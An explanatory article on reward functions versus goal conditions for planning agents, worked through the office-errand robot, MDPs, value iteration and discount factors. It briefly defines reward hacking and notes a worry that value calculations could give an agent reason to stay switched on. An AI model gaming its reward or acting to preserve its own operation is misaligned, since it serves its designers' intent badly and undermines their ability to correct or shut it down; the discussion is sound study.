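# Specifying a planning agent's goals through reward functions: goal-directed and process-oriented designs and how they fail

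## What does a designer have to tell a planning agent?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions by looking ahead. A planning agent, which may be a robot or only a piece of software, has a model of its surroundings that predicts where each available action leads. The agent compares plans by their predicted outcomes, but the predictions alone give it no reason to prefer one outcome, such as delivered coffee, to another, such as a clean lab. The designer has to tell it which outcome is better, and sometimes by how much.

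A designer can tell a planning agent what to achieve in two main ways. The first is to write down a condition that the plan must make true, after which the task is over. The second is to assign numbers to situations and have the agent collect the highest total it can. AI planning traditionally used conditions. The numbers come from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run operations such as warehouses and queues, where Richard Bellman introduced the underlying model in 1957. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) is a long survey written to connect the two traditions. It uses one example throughout, a robot that runs errands in an office.

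### The robot and its office

The robot fetches coffee when its user asks for it, brings the user's mail from the mailroom, and tidies the user's lab. It works in five places: the coffee room, the hallway, the lab, the mailroom and the user's office. These form a ring, with the mailroom next to the office, and each move takes the robot to a neighbouring place. While it works, events it does not control also occur: mail arrives, the user wants another coffee, and the lab gets messier.

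A *state* describes this world at one moment using six facts: where the robot is, how tidy the lab is on a scale from 0 to 4, whether mail is waiting in the user's box, whether the robot is carrying mail, whether a coffee request is open, and whether the robot is carrying coffee. The first two facts have five possible values each and the other four are yes-or-no, which gives 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states. A state has to include everything that helps predict what happens next, so that also knowing the past would not improve the prediction. If the time mail had been waiting affected what happens next, the designer would have to add it to the state, which would increase the number of states.

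In each state the robot can take an *action*: move clockwise or counterclockwise, tidy, pick up mail, get coffee, hand over mail, or hand over coffee. Actions don't always work. Suppose the robot is in the office, the mailbox is empty, and the robot tries to move to the mailroom next door. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. Mail arrives independently with probability 0.2. If we ignore coffee and mess, the robot ends up in the mailroom with mail waiting (probability 0.18), in the mailroom with no mail waiting (0.72), in the office with mail waiting (0.02), or in the office with no mail waiting (0.08). These are *transition probabilities*, and they add up to 1 for any state and action.

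A fixed list of steps is a poor way to run such a robot, because the first spilled cup makes the rest of the list useless. The robot needs a *policy*, a rule that specifies which action to take in each state. Under one policy in the survey, when a request is open and the robot has coffee, it hands the coffee over if it is in the office. Otherwise it heads for the office, picking up any mail if its route passes through the mailroom. With seven actions and 400 states, the number of possible policies has 339 digits. That is too many to choose from by inspection, so the designer supplies a standard and an algorithm looks for the policy that does best by it.

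The usual model for all this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In the form given by the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section on decision processes, it has four parts:

- S, the set of states.
- A, the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R, the *reward function*, which gives a number to each state, or to each action or change of state. A negative number works as a penalty.

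The plain MDP also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. Variants drop that assumption.

Only the reward function, R, expresses what somebody wants. The states, actions and probabilities describe the office, so they can be checked by observation. Counting letters would reveal that mail turns up twice as often as the model predicts, but it wouldn't reveal that a penalty of 3 should have been 5. In reinforcement learning, where an agent finds its policy by trial and error, the designer often doesn't supply the probabilities, and the reward function becomes the main thing left to write. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis on designing reward functions, describes how people commonly write them by hand and revise them after each round of training until the behaviour looks right.

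### One wish, written twice

Suppose the user wants the lab tidy, no mail waiting and no coffee request open. The designer can write this as a *goal condition*, which is a statement about the world that a plan must make true. Here the condition is that tidiness is 4, the mailbox is empty and no coffee request is open. Twenty of the 400 states satisfy it.

In half of those twenty states, the robot is holding the mail. The mailbox is empty, so the condition is true, but the user has no letters. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will stop there, because handing over the letters takes an extra step. The designer can easily fix this by adding "and the robot carries no mail" to the condition, which leaves ten states.

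Classical planners treat any plan that reaches the goal as a success and all successes as equally good, so even the repaired condition gives the robot no reason to hurry, to bring coffee before tidying, or to do two chores well when the third is impossible. The condition also doesn't cover what happens after the robot reaches the goal, and in this office the goal is soon undone. If mail and coffee requests each arrive with probability 0.2 per step, and the robot rests once it is done, the probability that the condition still holds is at most 0.64 after one step and about 0.11 after five. This is one reason designers turned to rewards.

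The same wish can be expressed as a reward on states, using the figures that Boutilier and colleagues suggest. An open coffee request counts −3. Undelivered mail, whether in the box or in the robot's hands, counts −2. A lab at tidiness i counts i − 4, so a perfectly tidy lab counts 0 and the messiest counts −4. A state's reward is the sum of these values. It ranges from −9, when everything is wrong, to 0, which occurs in exactly the ten states that satisfy the repaired goal condition.

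So the same outcome is best under both versions. The reward also grades the other 390 states, which introduces trade-offs that were not in the goal condition. One open request is now exactly as bad as a lab three notches below tidy, and the user may disagree. The survey gives the numbers only as an illustration. Nothing about the office determines them, so someone has to decide how much mess to accept in exchange for a cup of coffee.

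Grading single moments is still not enough to grade a policy, which produces a whole course of events. The reward accumulated over that course is the *return*. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that count towards it. With a horizon of, say, twenty steps the designer can simply add up twenty-one rewards, one for the starting state and one after each step. But the errands never end, and over an endless future plain sums stop being informative: as the textbook points out, a dollar every day and a hundred dollars every day both add up to infinity. The common remedy is a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, by which a reward is multiplied for each step it is delayed. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the world passes through, the discounted return is

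G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + …

Take γ = 0.9 and look at three moments. The robot stands in the office with a cup of coffee, a request is open, there is no mail, and the lab is at tidiness 3, so the reward is −3 − 1 = −4. The robot hands over the coffee without spilling it, and only the slight mess remains: −1. Then mail arrives: −2 − 1 = −3. The three moments contribute

−4 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−3) = −4 − 0.9 − 2.43 = −7.33.

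If the robot had waited one step before handing over the cup, the rewards would have been −4, −4 and −3, and their discounted sum −10.03. Prompt delivery gets the higher return, although nobody told the robot to be prompt. Because the robot cannot know in advance that mail will come at the third moment, it compares policies by their *expected* return, which weights each possible course of events by its probability. The designer also chooses how strongly to discount, and some researchers would rather use the *average reward* per step for a robot like this one.

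A goal condition can also be expressed in an MDP. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard construction. The goal states are absorbing, so the agent never leaves them and receives no further penalties there. Reaching one may bring a reward, and each step on the way may carry a small penalty. Since both kinds of specification can use numbers, they are distinguished by whether the task ends. A *goal-directed design* has a finishing point, while in a *process-oriented design* the task and the reward continue.

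### Two meanings of "process"

The term "process-oriented" goes back to Boutilier and Puterman's *Process-Oriented Planning and Average-Reward Optimality* (1995), which uses an earlier version of the same robot. The paper applies the term to problems that may have no state where the agent should stop acting, and contrasts them with problems in which the agent must bring about a goal state, after which the world is no longer of interest. Planning papers also call designs with a finishing point "goal-oriented" or "task-oriented".

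Work on language models uses the word "process" in an unrelated sense. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on school arithmetic problems and compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on every step of the written reasoning, which they call process-based. *VeriGate* (2026) defines the two kinds of reward formally. An *outcome reward*, R(x, y), is a single number for a problem x and a complete solution y. A *process-based reward*, r(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, yₜ), scores each new step yₜ given the problem and the earlier steps. A second model, trained to judge steps, usually assigns these scores. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, found such models used in mathematics, programming, robotics and software agents.

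The two meanings are easy to confuse because the office robot also receives a reward at every step, but that reward depends on whether a request is open, not on what the robot is doing. While a request is open, the robot gets −3 whether it is hurrying down the hallway with a full cup or standing idle in the lab. A process-based reward for the same chore would score individual actions, such as heading to the coffee room, filling the cup and turning the right way afterwards. To assign those scores, the designer would need to know a good way of fetching coffee, which isn't necessary for setting the −3. A process-based reward can also be used for a task that ends. An arithmetic problem is over once the answer is on the page, even if every step earned a reward.

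### What the designer wants and what the agent gets

The designer and the agent are separate parties. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on what rewards can express, treats this as a separate case, in which the preferences belong to the designer and the agent receives a signal that is supposed to reflect them. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *specified reward* is the function the agent receives. *Misspecification* is a difference between the two. For example, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a self-driving car that may learn to drive recklessly because its reward counts speed and leaves out safety. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent gets a high specified reward in a way that serves the intended objective badly.

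The office robot has a gap that is much harder to spot. Its mail penalty applies while letters are in the box or in the robot's hands. Under the basic rules, the robot can end the penalty only by giving the letters to the user. To illustrate a point about probabilities, Boutilier and colleagues also describe a variant in which the robot may spill its coffee on the way out of the hallway. Whenever it loses coffee while carrying mail, even by handing the cup over, there is a 0.5 chance that it loses the mail too. If this variant used the reward above, a lost letter would end the penalty just as a delivered letter does. Changing the −2 would not help, because none of the six facts in the state records whether the user has the mail, so a reward on these states cannot distinguish the two cases.

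Whether the reward was already misspecified under the basic rules, when the robot never dropped anything, depends on the definition. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the policy that the agent derives from it fails to meet the user's expectations. By that definition, the mail penalty is fine until letters start going missing. If misspecification is instead a mismatch between the reward and the objective, the penalty was misspecified from the start, but the flaw had no effect under the basic rules. The first definition has the advantage that it can be tested in practice. The second is probably more useful to a designer, because it covers the flaw before the robot becomes able to drop things.

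Either way, somebody has to find out what the intended objective is, and asking the user doesn't always work. *Expectation Alignment* describes a supervisor who is mistaken about what certain buttons do. No reward function both leads the agent to the outcome this supervisor wants and looks correct to the supervisor, so a search for the supervisor's "true" reward function cannot succeed. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asks people to compare possible courses of events instead of writing numbers, then measures how far their preferences agree with those the reward function implies. For the office robot, a user who ranked "letter delivered" above "letter lost" would expose the faulty penalty, provided that somebody had included the lost letter among the options. The measure can also mislead the designer if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they really believe.

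## Why write a reward instead of a goal condition?

Designers usually describe a classical planner's task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the kinds of objects and the available actions, and another gives the starting state and the goal condition. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris and a package that has to get to London. A plan is a list of actions (load, drive, unload), and any list that ends with the package in London satisfies the goal.

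Ignoring what happens after the goal is reached makes sense in classical planning, which assumes that the planner knows the starting state, each action has one certain result, and the world changes only when the agent acts. A package unloaded in London therefore stays there unless the agent moves it. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) reviewed papers from the planning conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996. Of the 67 that presented a planning algorithm and defined the problem clearly, 55 treated all plans that reach the goal as equally good.

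### One goal at a time

A designer could have the user give the office robot a goal, which the robot plans for and achieves before waiting for another. Boutilier and Puterman call this cycle "Get goal; Achieve goal" and give four reasons against it.

Some chores, such as keeping the lab tidy, are never finished, so the robot can't achieve them and then stop. Classical planners do have maintenance goals, but mostly as constraints that apply while the robot pursues another goal. For example, the robot must not mess up the lab while it fetches coffee, but this constraint lapses once the user has the coffee.

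Users also make requests while the robot is busy. If someone asks for coffee during a clean-up, a robot that takes requests in order will finish cleaning the lab first, which may not be what the user wants. If new requests displace old ones, some old ones may never be fulfilled. Boutilier and Puterman therefore model a request as an event, like the arrival of mail, that changes one fact in the state. The robot weighs the open request against everything else it could be doing, and doesn't have to respond immediately or at all.

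A robot that works on a single goal also misses chances to combine errands. Suppose it is carrying coffee to the office by way of the mailroom, and the box has mail in it. Picking up the mail on the way takes one action. If the robot ignores the mail until it has delivered the coffee, it has to go back to the mailroom and return, which adds two moves.

The last objection is that the robot does nothing between goals, although it could be preparing for the next request. If mail arrives often and nothing else is urgent, the robot would do well to wait near the mailroom.

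### No state to stop in

The repaired goal condition from the office example covers all the chores, but it soon fails again. Boutilier and colleagues write that the office has no "explicit and persistent goal states", so a plan that ends at the goal cannot account for mail and requests that arrive later.

A goal planner is indifferent between the ten states that satisfy the condition, which differ only in where the robot is and whether it holds a cup of coffee. All ten also have the same reward, 0. But suppose the user now asks for coffee, every action works, and nothing else happens. A robot in the office with a full cup hands it over at once and receives a single penalty of −3. A robot in the lab without coffee must move at least once to reach the coffee room, get coffee, and move at least once more to reach the office before it can hand over the cup. It receives the −3 penalty at least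 four times, for a total of −12 or worse. The return is therefore higher for the robot in the office, and a policy that maximises return will prepare for requests without being told to.

The agent may prepare too early. None of the six facts in the state records how long the coffee has been standing, so the agent is rewarded highly even if it waits in the office with a cold cup.

### A goal condition as a special case of reward

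Designers can use rewards without giving up goals, because they can convert a classical goal condition into a reward by changing the model a little at a time.

The designer first makes the goal states absorbing, as in the standard construction described earlier. This assumption is false for the office, because mail keeps coming.

A reward function can give a single positive reward B for entering a goal state and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. In a deterministic world, every plan that reaches the goal then has return B, however long it takes, and every other plan has return 0. All successful plans are therefore equally good, as in classical planning. Where actions can fail, a policy that reaches the goal with probability p has expected return pB, so the best policy is the one most likely to succeed.

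Finally, the designer can charge a cost c for each action. A plan that reaches the goal after n actions now has return

B − cn,

and shorter plans beat longer ones. Boutilier and colleagues note a condition for keeping the total within bounds: the agent must be able to reach the goal with certainty. Otherwise it might go on paying for actions forever.

Once actions have costs, the size of B matters. If B = 10 and c = 1, a plan of twelve actions returns −2, so an agent that can stand still for zero reward does better by never starting. The size of B can also change which of two policies is better. Suppose a quick policy takes four actions and succeeds with probability 0.7, a careful one takes nine and succeeds with probability 0.95, and each uses all its actions whether or not it succeeds. With B = 10, their expected returns are 7 − 4 = 3 and 9.5 − 9 = 0.5, so the quick policy is better. Raising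 B to 100 changes the returns to 66 and 86, which makes the careful policy better. The goal condition doesn't specify B, so the designer has to choose it.

The conversion doesn't work in reverse. Haddawy and Hanks use *utility* for a number that measures how good a whole course of events is. They asked when an agent can simply maximise the probability of reaching its goal and still always choose the plan with the highest expected utility. The answer is that utility may take only two values, a high one, u₁, if the goal holds at the end and a low one, u₀, if it doesn't. The expected utility of a plan is then

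u₀ + p(u₁ − u₀),

which rises with p. If some successes are better than others, the rule can fail. Compare a certain delivery worth 6 with a delivery worth 10 that fails one time in ten and is then worth nothing. The risky delivery has the higher expected utility, 9, but an agent that looks only at the probability of success will choose the certain one.

### Choosing the numbers

A reward function can express more than a goal condition, but the designer has to choose its numbers. Boutilier and Puterman prefer penalizing unmet objectives, partly because rewarding met ones risks rewarding a single achievement repeatedly.

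An example from Boutilier and colleagues shows how sensitive a robot's behaviour can be to the exact reward values. The robot holds both the mail and the coffee and has time for one more action. Handing over the mail always works and brings a reward of 1. Handing over the coffee brings 3 but works only 30% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.9 and the robot delivers the mail. If the designer had written 4 instead of 3, the expected reward for coffee would be 1.2 and the robot would deliver that instead. The choice switches when the reward for coffee is 3⅓, and few users could say whether they value coffee at more or less than that.

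Over a longer period, a low reward for a chore can mean that it never gets done. Boutilier and Puterman describe a case in which mail matters far more than tidiness and arrives constantly, so under the best policy the robot never stops to tidy the lab. Suppose that the best available cleaning trip leaves mail undelivered for eight extra steps, at a penalty of 2 per step, and keeps the lab two notches tidier for fifteen steps. The trip adds 16 in mail penalties. If each notch is worth 1 per step, the trip gains 30 and the robot goes. If each notch is worth 0.5, the trip gains 15 and the robot keeps delivering mail. When there is always more mail, the robot faces the same comparison each time and never cleans.

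This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a user who cares very little about the lab may be happy with the result. But a designer who wrote 0.5 to mean "tidy up when you can" will be surprised, because the number doesn't guarantee the lab any share of the robot's time. A goal condition that includes a tidy lab prevents the planner from trading it away, but if somebody locks the lab, no plan satisfies the condition, and bringing only the coffee earns no credit.

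The usual reward is a weighted sum of separate criteria. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, count choosing the weights among the hardest tasks for people who use MDPs to support decisions. Even when every criterion has a weight of 1, their relative importance depends on the units. Measuring tidiness from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 4, for example, would make it 25 times as important. Researchers have also developed algorithms that find the best policies for all possible weights. A user could then compare what the robot would do under each policy and choose a behaviour, which is probably easier than choosing weights. Someone would still have to notice that some of those policies leave the lab dirty.

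### The case for keeping goals

Rewards can express classical goals and much else, but Haddawy and Hanks defend goals mainly because they make plans easier to find. Given the goal "no open coffee request", a planner can search its list of actions for one with that effect and find "hand over coffee". This action requires the robot to be in the office with coffee, so the planner looks for actions that bring about those two facts, and it continues backwards until it reaches the present state, without ever considering irrelevant actions such as tidying. At the other extreme, a utility function only returns a number for a complete course of events. The planner then has to generate whole plans, predict their outcomes and compare the scores, with no information about how to improve a poor plan.

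Haddawy and Hanks look for a middle way. They keep the goals visible and give each one its own utility function, so that a plan can satisfy it partly. In the simplest version, the utility of a course of events is

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + kᵣUᵣ,

where each Uᵢ measures how well the plan meets one goal, Uᵣ measures the use of resources such as fuel, and the k's are weights. If the goal is to put a block on top of a red block, putting it on a block of another colour might score 0.7. Deadlines can be soft too. In their main example, a truck should deliver four tons of tomatoes within 240 minutes. Deliveries after that lose value steadily, and after 280 minutes they are worth nothing.

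This model still needs numbers, but it comes with a method for finding them. The designer might ask the user what size of guaranteed delivery would be as good as an even chance of four tons or none. An answer of two tons indicates that the user values each ton equally. Adding up the values of the goals also requires that the value of meeting one goal doesn't depend on whether the plan meets the others. A loaded truck with no fuel is useless, so "loaded and fuelled by seven" has to be a single goal.

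Two planning programs provide some evidence that explicit goals help a planner. PYRRHUS builds plans piece by piece and drops an unfinished plan when even its best possible completion would be worse than a plan it has already found. On 13 cargo-delivery problems, rules of thumb written for reaching goals also sped up the search for the *best* plan, generally by a larger factor than they did the search for any successful plan. DRIPS starts with vague plans and fills in only the promising ones. In a tomato-delivery problem, it found the best plan after evaluating 12 of 41 possible plans, and in a medical problem with over 6,000 plans, it ruled out 89% without evaluating them individually. These are small tests in a few settings, but they show that a planner can weigh costs and deadlines and still use search methods that depend on goals.

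The middle way still assumes that the task ends. Haddawy and Hanks allow maintenance goals, such as keeping the temperature between 65 and 75 degrees from nine to five, but each covers a fixed interval. A designer could give the office robot such a goal for every working day, but it would not lead the robot to finish the day in a good position for the next morning.

### What having a goal says about preferences

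Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, ask what somebody who has a goal must prefer. It can't be that every outcome in which the goal holds is better than every outcome in which it doesn't. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get them after a very long time, or slip on a peel along the way, and some of these successes are worse than some failures. So they define a goal by comparing outcomes that are otherwise the same. If g is the goal and r stands for everything else about the outcome, then g is a goal when

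(g, r) is at least as good as (not g, r), for every r.

By this test, wearing a raincoat is not a goal for someone who likes wearing one in the rain but dislikes it in the sun. Staying dry may be a goal, and Wellman and Doyle call it a deeper expression of the same preference. If a designer makes wearing the raincoat the agent's goal, the agent will also wear it on sunny days.

The definition also lets us count the comparisons that a set of goals leaves undecided. Suppose the user has three goals: coffee delivered, mail delivered and lab tidy. A plan can achieve any combination of them, from none to all three, which makes eight combinations and 28 pairs to compare. With everything else equal, the goals decide a comparison only when one combination includes everything in the other and something more. That is true of 19 pairs. The other nine, such as coffee alone against mail alone, or coffee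 alone against mail and a tidy lab, are undecided. A reward decides all 28, and it also decides comparisons in which other things are not equal, such as whether a tidy lab justifies late coffee.

Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals are useful approximations to preferences. Goals help a planner organise its search, but they can't be the only basis for choosing what to do. This seems right for the office robot, because most of its difficult choices are between outcomes that its goals don't rank.

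### How planners and agents get their tasks today

Goal conditions are still the normal way to state a planning task. In the 2026 numeric tracks of the International Planning Competition, goals are logical formulas in a version of PDDL. Language models can now solve tasks stated this way. Corrêa and colleagues gave several models the PDDL files for 360 new tasks and accepted any plan that a checking program found valid. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best classical planner solved 234. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that other researchers use language models to write the PDDL problem and a conventional planner to solve it. The language model then writes the goal condition, and it can leave something out just as a person can.

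Agents that talk to users and operate software often get their instructions in ordinary language, but the test of success can still be a goal condition. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes one example, the benchmark τ-Bench, in which an agent passes if the conversation ends with the simulated world in a prescribed state, regardless of how the agent got it there. The paper points out that this check ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

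Tests of robots may ignore even the final state. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) uses an evaluation, which it describes as standard, in which a run succeeds if the condition holds at any moment. A robot that puts a cube in the right place and then knocks it away still succeeds. A reward can also be based on a goal. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) instructs a language model to write down a goal state at the start and keep it for the whole task. The model may later specify which object is meant or add the next stage of the original instructions, but it may not add other goals. The goal state therefore can't account for the interruptions that Boutilier and Puterman had in mind.

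Some robotics researchers now want tests closer to the office example. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) evaluates an OpenAI model on twelve existing robot benchmarks and proposes a new kind. Its prototype scores how useful the outcome is instead of checking for a fixed goal state, and the simulated world keeps changing while the agent thinks. The model sometimes concentrated on its current step and lost track of other changes it had caused, such as a refrigerator it had left open. A goal condition would catch this only if whoever wrote it had thought of the refrigerator. Judging usefulness can catch it even if nobody had, but this requires a reliable judge, which the paper lists among its unsolved problems.

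## How does a policy pursue accumulated reward over a long horizon?

A reward function assigns a reward to one state at a time, but the action that brings the most reward at the next step may lead to states with low reward later. A planning agent therefore needs to know how much total reward will follow each state. This is the state's *value*, and many methods for finding a good policy calculate or learn it.

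### From reward to value

The *value function* of a policy gives, for every state, the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. Listing every possible course of events would take far too long, but Bellman's work in the 1950s supplied a shortcut: the return from a state is the reward in that state plus the discounted return from the next one. For a policy π, which takes action π(s) in state s,

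V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where Σ means adding up over all possible next states s′. The value function of the best policy, V*, satisfies a similar equation, with the best available action in place of the policy's action:

V*(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′).

Both are *Bellman equations*. An agent that knows V* needs to look only one step ahead, because the value of the next state already accounts for everything after it.

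The unknown V* appears on both sides, so the equation doesn't give it directly. *Value iteration* starts with a rough value for each state, such as its reward, puts these values into the right-hand side to get better values on the left, and repeats this with the new values. Each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge to V* from any starting values.

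For example, a robot might move among three rooms in a row. It receives a reward of 0.5 for each step in the side room, 0 for each step in the corridor, and 1 for each step in the main room. At each step, it can stay or move to a neighbouring room. Moves always succeed, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Room | Reward (start) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
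| Side room | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.36 | 2.04 | 8.6 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 2.44 | 9 |
| Main room | 1 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 10 |

In round 1, the corridor gets its first value, 0.9 × 1, from the main room next door. Staying is still the best action in the side room, with a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Staying is also better in round 2, at 1.36 against 1.31 for moving to the corridor. In round 3, staying would give 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.355 = 1.72, while moving to the corridor gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.71 = 2.04. From then on, the best action in the side room is to leave.

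### Getting into position

The corridor has the lowest reward of the three rooms but a higher value than the side room, because it is next to the main room. The robot gives up 0.5 reward for one step to pass through it. The corridor has this value even though nobody wrote a reward for being there. The same calculation gives value to a charged battery or an unlocked door, and some researchers worry that it would also give an agent a reason to stay switched on.

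The same calculation determines where the office robot should wait between errands. Boutilier and colleagues suggest the coffee room if requests are likely and unfilled ones carry a large penalty, but with enough mail the mailroom can be better. Suppose waiting in the right room shortens an errand by two steps. At the penalties used earlier, 3 per step for coffee and 2 for mail, this avoids a penalty of 6 on each coffee request and 4 on each mail delivery. The mailroom is then the better place to wait if mail arrives more than 1.5 times as often as coffee requests. A designer who wants the robot to wait somewhere else, perhaps because it blocks the mailroom door, has to include that preference in the reward.

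### When the clock matters

How much immediate reward an agent should give up for later reward depends on how long it has left. When the agent has a fixed number of steps, called a *finite horizon*, the best action may depend on how many remain as well as on the state.

Boutilier and colleagues show this with the earlier choice between delivering mail, which is worth 1 and always succeeds, and delivering coffee, which is worth 3 but is handed over successfully only 30% of the time. The robot collects these rewards at every step after the delivery. This time it starts empty-handed, and the example ignores travel, so each errand takes one action to fetch the item and one to hand it over.

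With two actions left, the robot has time for only one attempt at a delivery, so mail wins by 1 to 0.9, as before. With three actions left, the mail is worth 2, because it stays delivered for an extra step. The coffee is now worth more, because the robot can try twice. It succeeds at the first attempt with probability 0.3 and collects 3 for two steps, or at the second with probability 0.21 and collects 3 once:

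0.3 × 6 + 0.21 × 3 = 2.43.

So in the same state, with the same rewards, the robot should fetch coffee if it has three actions left and mail if it has two. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives an example from basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

A task with an *indefinite horizon* also ends, but nobody knows in advance when. Planning to reach a goal is the usual example. With an *infinite horizon*, as in the office, the robot has the same endless future ahead however long it has been working, so under discounting it can always use a policy that doesn't depend on how much time has passed.

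| Horizon | When the task ends | What the agent maximises | Does the best action depend on the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | After a fixed number of steps | Total reward | Usually |
| Indefinite | When the agent reaches the goal | Total reward, if the agent can reach the goal with certainty | No |
| Infinite | Never | Discounted return or average reward | No |

### The discount factor is part of the specification

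Consider an agent that must choose once between two options. Option A pays 1 at every step from now on. Option B pays nothing for 10 steps and then 2 at every step for ever. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the two returns are

A = 1/(1 − γ) and B = 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ).

At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, A is worth 10 and B about 7, so the agent takes A. At γ = 0.99, A is worth 100 and B about 181, so it takes B. The two are worth the same when 2γ¹⁰ = 1, or γ ≈ 0.933, and the agent prefers B above that value.

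Changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 gives the agent a different goal, even if the reward function stays the same. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the discount factor as part of the objective. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) discuss a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. They conclude that for common learning algorithms the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

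With a higher discount factor, the agent accepts longer delays, but for any discount factor below 1, a long enough delay still makes it settle for half the reward forever. If option B takes 100 steps to start giving reward, the agent chooses it only when the discount factor is above about 0.993. With 1,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.9993. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent can repeat either a printer loop, with an average reward of 1 per step, or a mail loop, with an average of 2. An agent with a discount factor below about 0.803 chooses the printer loop.

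A common rule of thumb is that rewards have much influence only within an *effective horizon* of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. This horizon is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. A reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value when γ is 0.99, but only 0.5% when γ is 0.9.

The number of steps also depends on how often the agent acts. If a robot decides once a minute with γ = 0.9, its effective horizon is ten minutes. If an engineer makes it decide every half minute and leaves γ at 0.9, the horizon shrinks to five minutes. To keep the old preferences, the engineer would have to raise γ to √0.9, or about 0.949, and halve the reward per step.

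Discounting can even stop an agent from reaching a goal. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) describe a robot on a line of positions numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A step costs 1 at position 0, 2 at position 1, and so on up to 5 at position 4. Walking to the goal has a total cost of 15, with no further cost after that. If the robot instead keeps pushing against the end of the line at position 0, it stays there and incurs a cost of 1 per step forever.

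Without discounting, staying costs an infinite amount and the robot walks. With a factor of 0.9, staying costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while walking costs

1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 4 + 0.6561 × 5 ≈ 11.4.

The best policy is now to stay. One step later the robot is in the same state and faces the same comparison, so it never leaves. With a discount factor of 0.92, the total discounted penalty is 12.5 for staying and about 12.1 for walking, so the robot sets off. A plain goal condition would have avoided the problem of the robot never leaving.

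For tasks that end, a policy that is best with discounting is also best without it if the discount factor is close enough to 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies discounting to the training of language models, proves this for any finite collection of reasoning problems of limited length. Any factor above a single threshold, itself below 1, works for the whole collection. The designer still has to find that threshold or choose a high factor and assume it is above the threshold.

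### When is discounting justified?

In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) trace discounting in biology, economics and machine learning to three broad origins. Someone may be impatient, something may prevent them from collecting a later reward, or the standard by which they measure rewards may change, as money does under inflation. In all three cases, it is best to wait to collect a growing reward as long as its percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate. If a reward grows by one unit per step from zero and the discount rate is 5% per step, the best time to collect it is after 20 steps, when one more unit is a gain of only 5%.

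The usual economic argument for discounting is that money received early can earn interest, so it is worth more than the same amount later. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11% per step. That rate may be reasonable for a trading program whose steps are years. But a delivered letter can't be invested to earn interest, and Boutilier and Puterman find the rate hard to justify for the office robot.

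The other common argument for discounting is that the task might end without warning. Suppose a robot breaks down with probability 1 − γ after each step. It then survives long enough to earn a reward t steps away with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards up to the breakdown equals the expected discounted return. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, uses this interpretation to explain the effective horizon as the average number of steps the robot lasts, which is ten at γ = 0.9. Ten steps is barely enough for an office robot to deliver one coffee, so this argument would support a discount factor much closer to 1.

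Using a constant discount factor to represent the chance of termination also assumes that this chance is the same everywhere. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a single discount factor may be inaccurate when termination depends on the state or the action. If the robot is more likely to break on the stairs than in the hallway, the designer should model the breakdown in the transition probabilities, as a move to an absorbing state with no reward. The agent can then account for the lower risk of avoiding the stairs when it plans, which it can't do if a constant discount factor is the only model of breakdown.

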